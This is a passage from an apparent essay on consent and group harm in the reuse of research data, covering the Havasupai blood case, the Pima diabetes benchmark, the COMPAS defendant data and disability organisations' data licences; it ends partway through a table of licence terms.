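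According to the later lawsuit, 23 papers and dissertations were based on the samples. Fifteen were about schizophrenia, inbreeding or migration, and tribal members objected to each subject for a different reason. Schizophrenia carries a stigma, and in a tribe of 650 people it could easily attach to everyone. Geneticists use "inbreeding" for a statistical measure of how closely related people's parents are, but to the Havasupai it implied a forbidden act that causes the death of a close relative. The migration studies concluded that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, while the Havasupai traditionally hold that they originated in the canyon. Edmond Tilousi, the vice chairman, called that origin "the basis of our sovereign rights", and some members worried that the research could weaken their claim to the land.

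### Discovery, banishment and lawsuits

In March 2003 Martin invited Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member who had given blood, to hear a doctoral student at ASU defend a dissertation. One chapter used Havasupai DNA to study migration. Tilousi asked whether the student had permission to use the blood and got no clear answer. The doctoral committee stopped the presentation and asked the student to remove the chapter.

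On 9 May the tribe issued a "banishment order" that barred ASU's professors and employees from the reservation and halted all medical research in Supai. The halt included a new project on diabetes and nutrition, so the tribe lost some of the help it had originally asked for. The university and the tribe then agreed on an outside investigation by Stephen Hart, a Phoenix lawyer. Hart's report, finished that December, was 152 pages long with 319 exhibits, and most later accounts of the case depend on it.

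The tribe and a group of its members filed separate lawsuits in early 2004. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009) reports that a federal judge dismissed the members' claims of lack of informed consent and breach of fiduciary duty, the special duty of someone in a position of trust. Claims of negligence and emotional distress went back to a state court, which dismissed both cases on a procedural point. Arizona requires anyone suing a public body to first send it a notice stating a sum they would accept and facts that support it. The tribe had asked for $50 million and the members for $10 million, and the judge thought they had not explained the figures.

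In November 2008 the Arizona Court of Appeals reversed this decision over one judge's dissent. The majority held that the notices contained enough facts. It also remarked that people naturally suffer a personal injury when someone runs unauthorised tests on their blood, even if they gave the blood voluntarily. This is the closest any court came to endorsing the tribe's view. But judges at that stage must assume the plaintiffs' account is true, and the court did not decide whether these tests were unauthorised.

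No court ever ruled on what the consent covered. On 20 April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and return the 151 remaining samples. The two sides also agreed to work together on health, education and economic development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). The university had already spent $1.7 million fighting the lawsuits. Carletta Tilousi and other members sang in Havasupai as an official unlocked the freezer that held the samples.

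A settlement binds only the people who sign it, so the case set no legal precedent on consent (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities*, 2024). Mello and Wolf wrote in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (2010) that the case left open what counts as adequate consent to store samples and use them in later, possibly unrelated studies.

### Markow's defence

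Markow has always denied wrongdoing. She says the forms "speak for themselves" about the range of studies, and that she kept them simple because many donors spoke English as a second language and few had finished high school. Donors could ask questions at any time. In a letter to the New York Times after the settlement, she wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the research, that a federal judge had dismissed the consent claim, and that the university settled to avoid the cost of further litigation.

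The science writer Ricki Lewis began defending Markow in *HeLa, the Havasupai, and Informed Consent* (PLOS, 2013). Lewis thought that a compelling story had made Markow a scapegoat, and argued in a second article, summarised by the Genetic Literacy Project, that the schizophrenia research "never happened". By Lewis's account, Markow tested only standard genetic markers and never published on schizophrenia in the tribe. Markow explained that researchers must find places where people's DNA differs before they can look for a gene behind any disease, and that she didn't find enough of them. Diagnosing schizophrenia properly would also have required long interviews, which the donors would have noticed.

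The anthropologist Jonathan Marks replied in *The Empire Strikes Back* (Anthropomics, 2013) that Markow had won grants to study schizophrenia in the Havasupai, and that an unsuccessful study is still a study. Cussins added in *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* (2013) that Lewis had apparently not spoken to any members of the tribe.

Both sides could be right about the laboratory work. Markow seems to have raised money for schizophrenia research and started on it, but not got as far as comparing people with and without the illness. Her point about ethics approval is weaker than it sounds. The committee approved her first proposal, titled "Schizophrenia: A Genetic Model", in January 1991, months after the first donors gave blood. The title suggests that she was fairly open with the university about her interest in schizophrenia, but the donors didn't hear about it. Even Marks,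 one of her harshest critics, thinks she did nothing worse than was common practice at the time.

### Did the donors authorise the later studies?

The tribe's complaint can be put as a short argument:

1. Consent authorises only what a person could understand themselves to be agreeing to.
2. The Havasupai donors could not have understood that they were agreeing to studies of schizophrenia, inbreeding or migration.
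3. So the donors did not authorise those studies.

One might reject the first premise because signatures often bind people to things they did not understand. A bank can usually hold a customer to terms the customer never read. The bank needs to rely on the signature, and so does a scientist who receives a blood sample from a colleague and was not there when the donor gave it. Kelly Lowenberg, in Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, accepts that the form's wording would permit the additional studies. But she argues that a form is only evidence of what the two sides agreed, and that the conversation around it is evidence too. Her view fits the purpose of research consent better than the comparison with a bank does, because a bank's terms largely protect the bank, whereas a researcher asks for consent so that people can decide what happens to them.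 A scientist who was not there for the conversation can also ask someone who was about it.

A more serious objection is that nobody can understand research that does not exist yet. The student whose dissertation exposed the affair used a type of genetic marker that was not available when the donors gave blood. If people could consent only to studies they can picture, researchers could never store samples for future use, and some valuable discoveries would be lost. But the standard for consent doesn't need to be this strict. A patient can agree to an operation without knowing each cut the surgeon will make. In the same way, a donor can agree to "research on any disease, with methods nobody has invented yet" if they understand how broad that permission is.

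The second premise has to be checked separately for each subject, because the form's wording covers some of them better than others.

Schizophrenia is the hardest case for the tribe to argue, because it is a behavioural and medical disorder in the ordinary sense and the script mentioned it. A donor in 1990 who read the form closely and listened to every word could have realised that the research might include it. But the script named schizophrenia only as an example of a complicated disease, and did not tell donors that a schizophrenia charity was paying for the collection of their blood. Martin had warned Markow that the tribe probably would not want this research, so she had reason to think that the missing information would affect people's answers. Someone who leaves out a fact for that reason can't rely much on the agreement that follows. The donors who spoke only to Benyshek clearly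 did not consent to the schizophrenia research, since he didn't know about it and could not have told them.

It is less clear whether consent covered the inbreeding research. Inbreeding can make people more susceptible to disease, so a geneticist might sincerely regard research on it as part of studying the causes of disorders. Probably few donors would have made this connection.

Migration research is the easiest case to judge. The form does not cover it even on Markow's reading, because where a people's ancestors lived thousands of years ago is not a disorder. The form asked people to agree to a purpose, so agreeing to research on disorders did not mean agreeing to research on migration. That holds even if, as Markow might answer, the laboratory work is the same because the markers that help to find a disease gene also help to trace ancestry.

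Lewis notes that the form also told donors they could withdraw consent at any time. Anyone who relies on the form's broad wording has to accept this line as well. Donors could hardly withdraw from studies they did not know about, and when they found out and asked for their blood back, the university refused.

Many scientists reply instead that the benefits of unrestricted research outweigh an individual's control over a sample. *Havasupai blood case marks a loss for science*, an opinion piece from April 2010, called DNA "a waste product" that people shed all the time, and argued that using it does no harm if it is anonymous. But the Havasupai papers named the tribe, and harm to a group is a separate problem. The scientists' reply also doesn't show that the donors authorised anything. It is an argument that researchers may sometimes go ahead without authorisation, which is true, and US rules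 allow it when the risk is minimal and asking would be impractical. David Karp, a doctor in Texas who has studied consent to DNA research, asked whether scientists would have to build "some massive database of people's wishes".

That is a fair worry for large collections. *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* (Couzin-Frankel, 2010) reports that a US government database held DNA and health records for 188,000 people by 2010. But if only 3% of them objected, that would be 5,640 people. In Supai the researchers had one village and one council to ask, and Martin had known people there for decades. They could have asked with very little effort, and the main risk to the research was that people would say no.

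The argument therefore holds fully for the migration research and for everyone Benyshek asked. For the schizophrenia research on the 1990 samples, it holds only if what the researchers left out counts as well as what they wrote down.

### How researchers responded

For *Genomic Justice for Native Americans* (2013), the geneticist and bioethicist Nanibaa' Garrison interviewed chairs of ethics review boards and human genetics researchers at US institutions about the effects of the case. They said the lawsuit had made them more aware of Indigenous people's concerns about genetics, but most saw no direct effect on their own work. Those who did see an effect described protecting themselves by getting broader consent or by avoiding Indigenous communities altogether.

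People interviewed about their own practice may be wrong about what they do, and these interviews took place soon after the settlement. The result is still discouraging. A broader consent form would have protected Markow better in court, but the donors would have learned nothing more about schizophrenia from it. Avoiding Indigenous communities prevents another scandal, but their members then miss out on whatever researchers discover.

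Tribes became more cautious as well. The settlement "chilled research cooperation throughout Indian Country", according to Truthout's *Blood and Sovereignty*. Garrison later interviewed tribal leaders about genetics, and almost all of them alluded to the case, according to her account published by Seattle Children's. The case was not the only source of distrust, since the Navajo Nation had already stopped genetic research on its land in 2002, a year before Carletta Tilousi asked her question.

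Other commentators drew more useful lessons for review boards. PRIM&R's *Community Research, Ethics, and the Impact of the Havasupai Case* suggests that boards narrow the future uses listed in a consent form and audit studies after approving them, and that researchers ask the community for new consent before further studies. A 2015 article by Christine Grady and colleagues, quoted in NIH's *Arizona State University Case*, accepts broad consent but suggests extra limits for groups that may find some subjects sensitive, such as human evolution or ancestry. Such a limit on the Havasupai form would have required researchers to ask for consent again before the migration studies.

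### Which kind of consent could have covered the Pima file?

Ethicists distinguish several kinds of consent that the researchers at Gila River might have asked for. The sentences on the right are invented examples of what a woman might have signed at her examination in 1975, before her measurements became one of the 768 rows in the Pima dataset.

| Kind of consent | What the person agrees to | Example |
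|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study or one stated purpose | "You may use my results to study diabetes." |
| Tiered | Whichever options they choose from a list | "Diabetes only / any disease / any research / ask me first" |
| Broad | A wide range of future research, within stated limits | "You may use my results in health research that an ethics board approves." |
| Blanket | Any future use, with no limits | "Anyone may use my results for anything." |
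| Dynamic | Continuing contact, with decisions as new uses arise | "Ask me about each new kind of use. I can change my mind." |

Specific consent would clearly have covered the 1981 paper on new cases of diabetes. It would probably also have covered the 1988 experiment with ADAP, an early neural network. The woman could not have pictured a neural network, but she had agreed to research on diabetes, and the network's task was to forecast it. Specific consent would not have covered a public file that anyone could use to test software for predicting fires under manholes. This kind of consent is easy to understand, but researchers have to go back to participants with every new idea.

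With tiered consent, the answer depends on which box she ticked. Lowenberg favours this approach and cites early research suggesting that people prefer to have options, and that having them helps people understand what they have agreed to. A 1975 form is unlikely to have offered "testing computer programs", but "any research" could include it. Keeping each person's choice attached to the data is difficult in practice, and the public file has no column for permission. If 100 of the 768 women had ticked "diabetes only", that file should have had 668 rows.

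Broad consent could have covered much of what machine learning researchers did with the records, depending on its limits. A limit such as "health research" would allow a program for predicting diabetes but not the work on manholes. A form that also mentioned "testing statistical methods" would allow both. But broad consent depends on somebody enforcing the limits. Once the file was on a public server, no board reviewed what people did with it, and users had no way to know that there were any limits.

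Blanket consent is the only kind that would definitely have covered everything. "Anyone may use this for anything, for ever" is perhaps the easiest sentence in the table to understand, and an adult can choose to give something away without conditions. Two objections are stronger here than the common one that blanket consent can't be informed because the person doesn't know what they are agreeing to. The study offered medical care in return for taking part, so a woman who needed a doctor might not have felt free to refuse. She also couldn't sign for the relatives whose diagnoses went into her pedigree score.

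The Gila River study could have used dynamic consent, though it sounds the least realistic option for 1975 because it now usually relies on a website or an app. The study was still examining people when Sigillito gave the file to the UCI repository, so staff could have asked returning women at their next visit, "We would like to put your results, without your name, in a collection that computer scientists around the world can copy. Is that all right?" The women could have answered without knowing what machine learning was.

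This would have worked only before the release. Afterwards, nobody using the file knew who the women were, and asking them about each use would have been absurd anyway. Couzin-Frankel describes a proposal that people lend their DNA for one study and take it back at the end. This could work for blood in a freezer, but a lender can't take back a file that thousands of people have copied. For a benchmark, the women's consent was needed most for the decision to publish it.

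### When donors have died

The youngest women in the file were 21 when doctors examined them, so a woman examined in 1975 would now be at least 72. Many of the 768 have probably died. Those who have died can't give new consent and are no longer human subjects under the Common Rule.

Death does not extend the permission a person gave. If a woman agreed only to diabetes research, it would be strange for her record to become available for every other purpose when she died. We generally think people should keep promises to the dead, such as promises about how to use a bequest. The case is harder when a woman said nothing about later uses, because there is no promise to keep and anyone who answers for her is guessing.

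Relatives are the obvious people to ask. In 2013 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an agreement with the family of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman whose cancer cells became a standard laboratory tool after doctors took them in 1951 without her consent. Research on the cells continues, but NIH projects need approval from a committee that includes members of her family, as Cussins describes. Her relatives can't strictly consent for her, but they can say what she would probably have wanted, and they have their own interest because they share her genes.

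Asking the women or their children for consent is much harder when the table has no names, because nobody can trace a row to a particular family. Researchers could ask the Akimel O'odham as a people, but that would be group consent, which rests on a community's authority, not on what any one woman agreed to.

The Havasupai donors' families had one advantage because the samples were physical objects that could be returned. Dianna Uqualla, the tribe's vice chairperson in 2004, wanted all of the blood back, including blood from people who had since died, so that the tribe could bury it with a ceremony. The settlement made it possible to return the samples that were left.

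### What international standards now ask

The Declaration of Helsinki is the best-known international statement on research ethics. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted it in 1964. *Ethical Guidance in Human Paleogenomics* describes both the declaration and the earlier Nuremberg Code as responses to the experiments of Nazi doctors. Under the October 2024 revision, researchers should obtain consent for collecting, processing and storing data that could identify someone, and for any "foreseeable secondary use". If getting consent is impossible or impracticable, they may use stored data only after an ethics committee has approved the study.

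For collections meant for many uses over an indefinite time, the 2024 text refers to the association's Declaration of Taipei, last revised in 2016. The declaration lets people consent to unspecified future uses, but only if they have been told the collection's purpose and risks, who can get access, how it protects their privacy, who governs it and, where relevant, about commercial use and transfers to other institutions. They can change their consent or withdraw identifiable data at any time. If the data will be made non-identifiable, staff must warn people that they may never learn what happens to it and will no longer be able to withdraw it.

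This is close to broad consent with oversight by a governing body, and it would have helped the Havasupai. Donors would have known that their samples could go to other laboratories, and a committee would have had to approve the schizophrenia and migration studies. The committee might still have approved them, since one at ASU did approve a project on schizophrenia.

It is less certain that either declaration applies to the Pima dataset. Neither is a law, and both are mainly about medical research and data that can identify someone. A stranger could not easily tell which woman a row describes, but someone with old clinic records might be able to match her age, blood pressure and number of pregnancies. It would also be unfair to judge a 1990 donation by a 2024 text.

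The declarations are more useful as a guide for people who publish medical data now. Before releasing a table like this one, they would have to tell patients that a public release is permanent. The 2024 text also requires an ethics committee to monitor the continuing use of such a database, which no committee can do for a file that anyone may download without giving a name. To meet that requirement, a repository would have to ask users to apply for access, as the institute that ran the Gila River study now does with some of its newer data.

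## Harm to groups and consent by groups

Most reuse of medical records in the United States happens without asking the patients again, usually on the grounds that records without names can't hurt anyone. The Pima dataset leaves out the names of the 768 women in it but identifies their people, which is enough to make some kinds of harm possible.

### How records without names escape review

The Common Rule does not cover records from which a researcher can't readily identify anyone, and it exempts some uses of records that do identify people. One exemption is for publicly available data. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, a paper on brain scans, lists another for researchers who record the information without identifiers and don't contact or re-identify anyone. It also notes that the regulation never defines "readily", so each ethics board interprets the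 word for itself.

As a result, researchers have an incentive to remove identifiers instead of asking for consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, before 2017 a researcher whose new project went beyond the original consent had to find the patients and ask them, have a board waive consent, or remove the identifiers from the records. Suppose a researcher has 500 blood test results from a study of kidney disease and wants to use them to study alcoholism. Asking 500 people takes months and some will refuse, while deleting the column of names takes a minute and gives nobody the chance to refuse.

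In 2011 officials proposed a stricter approach that would have treated reused samples and data as potentially identifiable. However, *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, an article about a worldwide collection of DNA, notes that the proposal would have required only a general consent and exempted more studies from review. The 2017 revision left records without names outside the rule, but added a warning to consent forms for studies that collect identifiable data. The form must now state either that researchers may remove the names and later use the data without asking again, or that nobody will use the data for other research. Each form contains only one of these statements, so the patient can't choose between them.

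The exclusion seems to assume that research on a table can hurt people only by exposing them. On that assumption, research that can't expose anyone can't harm anyone and doesn't need anyone's permission.

One weakness of removing identifiers is that names are easier to recover than they used to be. Meeder and Doerr (2025), in *Our Theater of Anonymity*, argue that boards now perform a "theater of anonymity" when they check only whether identifiers have been removed, since almost all data could be re-identified. Better privacy technology might fix that, but it would not protect groups, which can be harmed even when every individual's anonymity is perfect.

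Publishing health data about a group can harm its members even when nobody can identify the individual patients. Suppose researchers test 100 of the 300 adults in a village and report that 40 of the 100 have hepatitis C. They name the village but none of the patients, and they keep the records perfectly secure. An employer in the next town who had assumed that perhaps one villager in fifty was infected now has reason to think it is closer to two in five, and will think so about every applicant from that village. A man who refused to take part is as badly off as a man who tested positive. If the researchers had left out the name of the village, the employer would have learned nothing about either of them.

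SACHRP, the HHS expert committee on research ethics, concluded in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that much AI research complies with the Common Rule but may not adequately protect people, because researchers rely on exemptions written before such research was common. It also thought that the most important harms of AI research fall on groups.

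Sending more studies to ethics boards would not alone solve this. SACHRP expected most boards to read the Common Rule's exclusion of long-range effects as a ban on considering harm to groups. A board that reviewed the Pima dataset could have noticed that the file named a people and still concluded that it had no authority to object.

### What a group can lose

Group harm is harm to people as members of a group, including members who gave no data. The term covers several different kinds of harm, and a dataset may cause one without the others.

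Stigma is the most familiar harm to groups, and research can contribute to it without naming any participants, as happened with two studies. In 2006 a geneticist in New Zealand reported that a gene variant associated with aggression was unusually common among Māori men, and newspapers soon wrote about a "warrior gene". CHIRON (2026), a discussion kit on research ethics, criticises the research for ignoring the history of oppression that still affects Māori communities. The kit also describes a 2011 Swedish study that found higher rates of death and suicide among transgender people who had had surgery than among people who were not transgender. Opponents of surgery cite the study as evidence that surgery does harm, but it can't show this because it didn't include transgender people who had not had surgery.

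A group can also lose its standing or a legal claim. Some Havasupai feared that research on migration would weaken their claim to the canyon where they live. Unlike stigma, this harm doesn't depend on outsiders thinking badly of anyone. The Havasupai hold the claim jointly, so no member could give it up on behalf of the rest.

It is less clear whether offence to shared beliefs counts as harm. Geologists contradict some people's religious beliefs when they date rocks, and hardly anyone thinks they need permission. Unlike those believers, the Havasupai supplied the research material. They gave their own blood for a purpose they cared about, and researchers used it to dispute their account of where they came from. Offence seems to matter more when the people offended made the research possible. Sometimes the worry goes beyond offence. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Growing Ethical Concerns on Group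 Harm in ‘Data-Centric’ Research*, quotes the researcher Maya Sabatello on Deaf people who use sign language, many of whom do not regard deafness as a disability. Participants in Sabatello's studies feared that others would use their data to try to eliminate the community.

Finally, researchers can use some group members' data to draw conclusions about members who gave none. Kusterbeck reports an example from Sara Meeder, who runs research ethics at a New York hospital. Suppose a program is trained to guess sexual orientation from volunteers' photographs. Somebody can then run it on a photograph of a person who never volunteered and has told nobody their orientation, and the guess can get that person into trouble even if it is wrong.

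### What a diabetes benchmark does to a people

The Pima dataset plausibly adds to stigma, since many students know the people's name only from the title of a diabetes file. Doctors had already made the association between the Pima and diabetes famous long before 1990, but the benchmark spread it to programmers. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. It would be better to take the name out of the title and keep it in the description, with some history. Some collections just call the file "diabetes", which would reduce the stigma but hide the fact that every record comes from one community. Users need to know that before they apply a result to anyone else.

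The file seems unlikely to cause the community to lose a legal claim. It contains only eight measurements and an outcome, with no information about who lived where or who took the water from the Gila River. A court might consider the argument over whether genes or the loss of farming caused the diabetes, but that argument comes from the medical study and would exist even if nobody had posted the file.

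As for shared beliefs, some Akimel O'odham may agree with Radin's objection to the family history score, but they have published no statement about the benchmark, and it would be presumptuous to be offended on their behalf.

Inferences about other members of the group are possible only if someone uses a model. Suppose a company sold one as accurate as ADAP, the neural network from 1988, which correctly classified 76% of the women who later developed diabetes and 76% of those who did not. In the dataset, where 35% of the women later developed diabetes, about 63% of its alarms would be correct. If the true rate among women at Gila River today were 10%, the model would correctly flag 76 of every 1,000 women and wrongly flag 216, so only 26% of its alarms would be correct. The other 74% would be false alarms, and women who were never in the study would bear the consequences, perhaps by paying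 more for life insurance.

The main group harm from using this file as a benchmark is probably a modest amount of stigma, repeated very often, that falls on people who never agreed to anything. That is much less than the Havasupai feared from the research on their blood, and it would be a mistake to treat the two cases as equally serious.

### The case for asking the group

Individual consent can't prevent harm of this kind, however well it works. The information ethicists Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum explained why in 2014 and called the problem the "tyranny of the minority". Suppose 500 of a shop's 10,000 customers tell it whether they are pregnant. The shop finds out which purchases the pregnant women in that group have in common, then looks for the same purchases among the other 9,500 customers, whose decision to keep the information private makes little difference.

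Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that a person who declines to join a study because it might harm their group remains at risk if other members take part. Even if all 768 women at Gila River had signed a perfect consent form, they would not have consented on behalf of their neighbours. Only someone who can decide for the whole community could do that.

Charles Weijer, a philosopher and doctor, and the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in 2000 that researchers match protections to the type of community. Many communities could help plan a study or comment on the results before publication. But Weijer and Emanuel reserved consent in the strict sense, with the power to refuse, for communities with a legitimate political authority, such as a tribe with an elected council. US rules already require consultation without a veto when researchers want to test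 emergency treatments on people too ill to consent. The researchers must first tell the local community about the study and invite comments, which the ethics board must take into account.

In 2019, Krystal Tsosie (a Diné geneticist and bioethicist), Joseph Yracheta and Donna Dickenson argued that research ethics overvalues individual consent and so ignores risks to tribes. This matters especially for small peoples, because in a tribe of 650, a result from 100 members is practically a result about everyone. If individual consent were enough, researchers could also get round a tribal council's refusal by recruiting members one at a time in the nearest city.

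None of this quite proves that researchers need a group's permission. A journalist can report that a town has a heroin problem without asking the mayor, and a woman can publish a memoir about her family's drinking even if her brothers would rather she didn't. Both may harm people who did not agree to it, so an advocate of group consent has to explain why research should be treated differently.

Part of the answer is that the memoir is about the author's own life, which gives the author a strong claim to tell it. Nobody at a distant university has a comparable claim to a people's medical records. The journalist is a harder case, because journalists must be able to report what a mayor would rather hide, as must researchers who investigate a government. But the Gila River researchers were there because the community let them in, and they depended on its members coming back every two years. Requiring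 permission is reasonable in a relationship like that, but it would be much less reasonable for everything anyone publishes about a group.

### Who counts as the group, and who speaks for it

The bioethicist Eric Juengst called group consent in genetics research "conceptually confusing, morally hazardous, and practically useless" in the title of a 1998 article. Geneticists study populations with common ancestors, and political borders rarely follow ancestry. A council can give permission only for its own citizens, but the findings apply to everyone with the same ancestors, including people under another government or none.

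This objection applies strongly to Gila River. The reservation is home to the Pee Posh as well as the Akimel O'odham, and other Akimel O'odham belong to the Salt River community near Phoenix, which has its own government. The description of the Pima dataset defines the women by their "Pima Indian heritage", not by citizenship. If the Gila River council had approved the file in 1990, people at Salt River would still have had their name linked to diabetes without being asked.

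Juengst also worried that asking a tribe for permission to study its genes makes the tribe look like a biological unit, an idea that has done Indigenous peoples a lot of harm. Waeiss and colleagues similarly warn that researchers may use a social group as a stand-in for the population they are studying, and add that researchers can also create new groups through their analysis. For example, a program might discover that people who walk less on Thursdays have more heart attacks. Nobody would have known these people were a group until the program ran, and they would have no council to ask for consent.

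These are strong objections to group consent as a general rule for genetics, but they are weaker when a benchmark carries a people's name. The stigma attaches to the name, so the people who bear it are the right ones to ask, whoever their ancestors were. Researchers could have asked at Salt River too, or left the name out of the title if that meant asking too many councils. The worry about biology is also fairly simple to answer, because the reason to ask the council is that it governs the place where the research happens, not that its citizens share genes. Incomplete protection may still be worth having, though Juengst is right that a council's refusal can't stop someone from studying its neighbours.

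Even a group with clear boundaries may not agree about who speaks for it. An elected council has the best claim, for the same reason that a city council can approve a road some residents oppose. But many Native people live outside any tribe's jurisdiction. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* reports that participants recommended model agreements, grounded in treaty rights, that would justify oversight by urban Native organisations or community advisory boards. Such oversight would fill a gap, but people in a city don't usually elect the organisation that provides their clinic, and may not know that it is making decisions for them.

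The hardest case for group consent is a member who wants to take part when the leaders refuse. Suppose a woman at Gila River with badly controlled diabetes wants to join a trial of a new drug, but the council has turned the trial down. Defenders of group consent usually reply that the group's permission is required in addition to the individual's, so nobody has to take part against their will, which is true but doesn't help her join the trial.

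A better reply is to limit what the council can refuse. The council could bar researchers from working on the tribe's land or publishing results under its name, but the woman could still join a trial in Phoenix that did not record her tribe. A delay can also be fairer than a ban. All of Us, a US programme that aims to recruit at least a million people for health research, accepted American Indian and Alaska Native volunteers but withheld their data from researchers while it consulted tribes.

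It also matters how much a group's refusal harms a member who wants to take part. A woman who can't join a drug trial may lose years of health, while one whose blood pressure can't be included in a public test file for programmers loses nothing that most people would notice. Harm to dissenting members is therefore a serious objection to group consent in medicine but a weak one in decisions about publishing a benchmark.

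### The 2025 argument over the Common Rule

An article on these questions by Carolyn Riley Chapman and colleagues went online in November 2023, and the *American Journal of Bioethics* printed it in early 2025 with 15 commentaries and an editorial. Its example was a 2019 genetic study of same-sex sexual behaviour, which used data from people who may not have expected research on that subject. The study posed little risk to these volunteers, but its findings concerned every gay and bisexual person.

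Chapman and colleagues identified three places where the Common Rule leaves groups out, and Kusterbeck reports Chapman's explanation of them. When an ethics board weighs a study's risks and benefits, it counts benefits to society but risks only to participants. The consent form must mention benefits to other people but need not mention harm to them. When a board decides whether to waive consent, it considers only the risk to the subjects. Chapman and colleagues thought that boards should consider group harm systematically and that participants should be told about it. They also called for more research and debate on how to change the regulation.

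One argument for the present rule is that a board that had to consider everything society might do with a finding would be guessing, and might block good research because the conclusion was unwelcome. A study showing that children in a factory town have lead in their blood could lower house prices and embarrass the town, but it could also get the lead removed. But boards already have to guess about society when they count the benefits of research, so it would be more consistent to let them guess about both benefits and harms, or about neither.

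Halmai, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Common Rule Revisions to Govern Machine Learning on Indigenous Data*, agreed with Chapman that the rule needs revision, and applied the argument to machine learning in health research with Indigenous peoples. They warned that without more attention to collective harm, the technology could bypass those peoples' right to govern themselves, which a United Nations declaration recognises. This claim goes further than Chapman's advice, which a board could follow by thinking carefully about how a study might harm a tribe, and still approve the study over the tribe's objections. For anyone who starts from self-determination, as Halmai and colleagues do, careful thought by outsiders can't replace a decision by the tribe.

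In the editorial, Waeiss and colleagues shared the worry about group harm but did not want to give ethics boards more work. They argued that boards already lack money and training, that little strong evidence shows that complying with boards protects participants, and that too much already depends on consent forms. Sabatello's experience supports part of this argument. Kusterbeck reports that board members who worry about a group often feel powerless to demand changes and settle for adding another paragraph to a form that is already too long.

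Waeiss and colleagues would place the responsibility on researchers, with help from their peers. At Stanford, for example, a faculty panel discusses possible harms to society with researchers before the researchers receive certain grants. The European Research Council has a similar process, and in complicated cases the researchers' promises become part of the grant contract. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began asking authors to discuss the possible consequences of their work. All these schemes take a lot of reviewers' time, and the editorial admits that they may become little more than a checklist.

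The conference requirement is perhaps the most relevant to benchmarks, because it applies to people who download a file and never deal with an ethics board. Chapman's three changes would not affect these people. Boards weigh risks, approve consent forms and grant waivers only for research with human subjects, and under the Common Rule a computer scientist using the Pima dataset isn't doing that kind of research. The changes might have led a board to ask the original diabetes researchers about the community's reputation. To cover later users, regulators would have to change the definition of a human subject. SACHRP came closer to this when it asked HHS to consider whether identifiability is still a useful limit on protection.

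*Wanted, but Elusive* (Chapman, 2025), a reply to critics published in March 2025, says that the main goal of the original article was to start a discussion. The results it wanted have been elusive. Since then, the US government has moved towards loosening the rule. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a critical newsletter article, quotes officials as saying that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". Chapman and SACHRP would both agree, but they wanted this to lead to more protection.

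### Defendants in the COMPAS data

Some of the most popular benchmarks contain data about people who have no organisation that could consent on their behalf. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It obtained scores for more than 18,000 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with later arrests. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black people had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23% of white people. ProPublica posted the data so that others could check its work, and researchers on algorithmic fairness adopted it as a standard test.

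The defendants in the COMPAS dataset did not consent to this use of their data. They were scored after an arrest, when few people feel free to refuse questions, and their court records were public without their agreement. ProPublica's file even includes their names and dates of birth. Researchers can use the Pima dataset without consent because they can't tell who is in it. This anonymity is supposed to make reuse acceptable, yet researchers can also use the COMPAS data without consent, even though it names people, because the information was already public.

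Group consent is hard to define here. The defendants have nothing in common except an arrest in the same county, and many would presumably prefer not to belong to the group. Public defenders or an organisation of former prisoners could give useful advice but would have no authority to consent for everyone. The defendants' interests also conflict. Black defendants as a group had a lot to gain from an investigation into whether the program treated them unfairly, but someone who was arrested once in 2013 and now has a steady job might reasonably want the whole file deleted.

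It would have been wrong to require consent for the investigation itself. It examined a tool that courts used on people with very little power, and reporters should not need permission to expose something like that. This justification is much weaker for the many later papers that use the file only to compare algorithms. Calculating an error rate doesn't require anyone's name, so whoever distributes a copy could delete the names without harming the research.

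Deleting the names from ProPublica's data would not remove the harm to Black defendants as a group. In the data, about 51% of Black defendants had a new arrest within two years, against 39% of white defendants. Someone who reads the outcome column as a record of who committed crimes will conclude that Black defendants are more dangerous. But the column records arrests, which also depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. It is too late to ask for consent, but a clear warning about this is still possible and would probably protect Black people in Broward County better than any consent procedure.

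### Three disability organisations write their own terms

Disability organisations have leaders and often a board, which a set of defendants lacks, but they cannot make law as a tribe can. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three disability organisations to find out whether such groups could set conditions on the use of their data in AI.

The organisations represented people with dwarfism and people with visual impairments. Each was putting together 400 annotated photographs that showed its members as they wanted others to see them, because AI image generators often depict disabled people badly. The organisations had good reason to be careful, since people had already used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome who sold sexual content.

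Choksi and colleagues first interviewed the project leader at each organisation for about 90 minutes about how the organisation made decisions. All three leaders attended a 90-minute online class on copyright and data licences, then each spent an hour with the researchers filling in a worksheet. They chose one of two standard licences from Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes ready-made copyright terms, and added their own clauses on credit, permitted uses, banned uses and values. The researchers answered questions but tried not to steer the choices.

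All three leaders chose the stricter licence, which requires users to give credit and to share anything they make from the data on the same terms. The terms they added to it differed a good deal. Choksi and colleagues withheld the full licences to keep the discussions confidential, but describe the main clauses.

| Organisation | What the licence allows | What it bans |
|---|---|---|
| Visually impaired people in Kenya | Research, training and testing AI, better accessibility, socially useful products | Altering the images, surveillance, pornography, defamation, use without credit |
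| A group led by the participant called P2 | Media, research, education and AI development, with commercial use under consideration | Surveillance, pornography, defamation, stigmatising content, profiling, re-identifying people |
| People with dwarfism | Fair inclusion in images of disability and diversity | Use by media, for-profit companies, the drug industry or entertainment |

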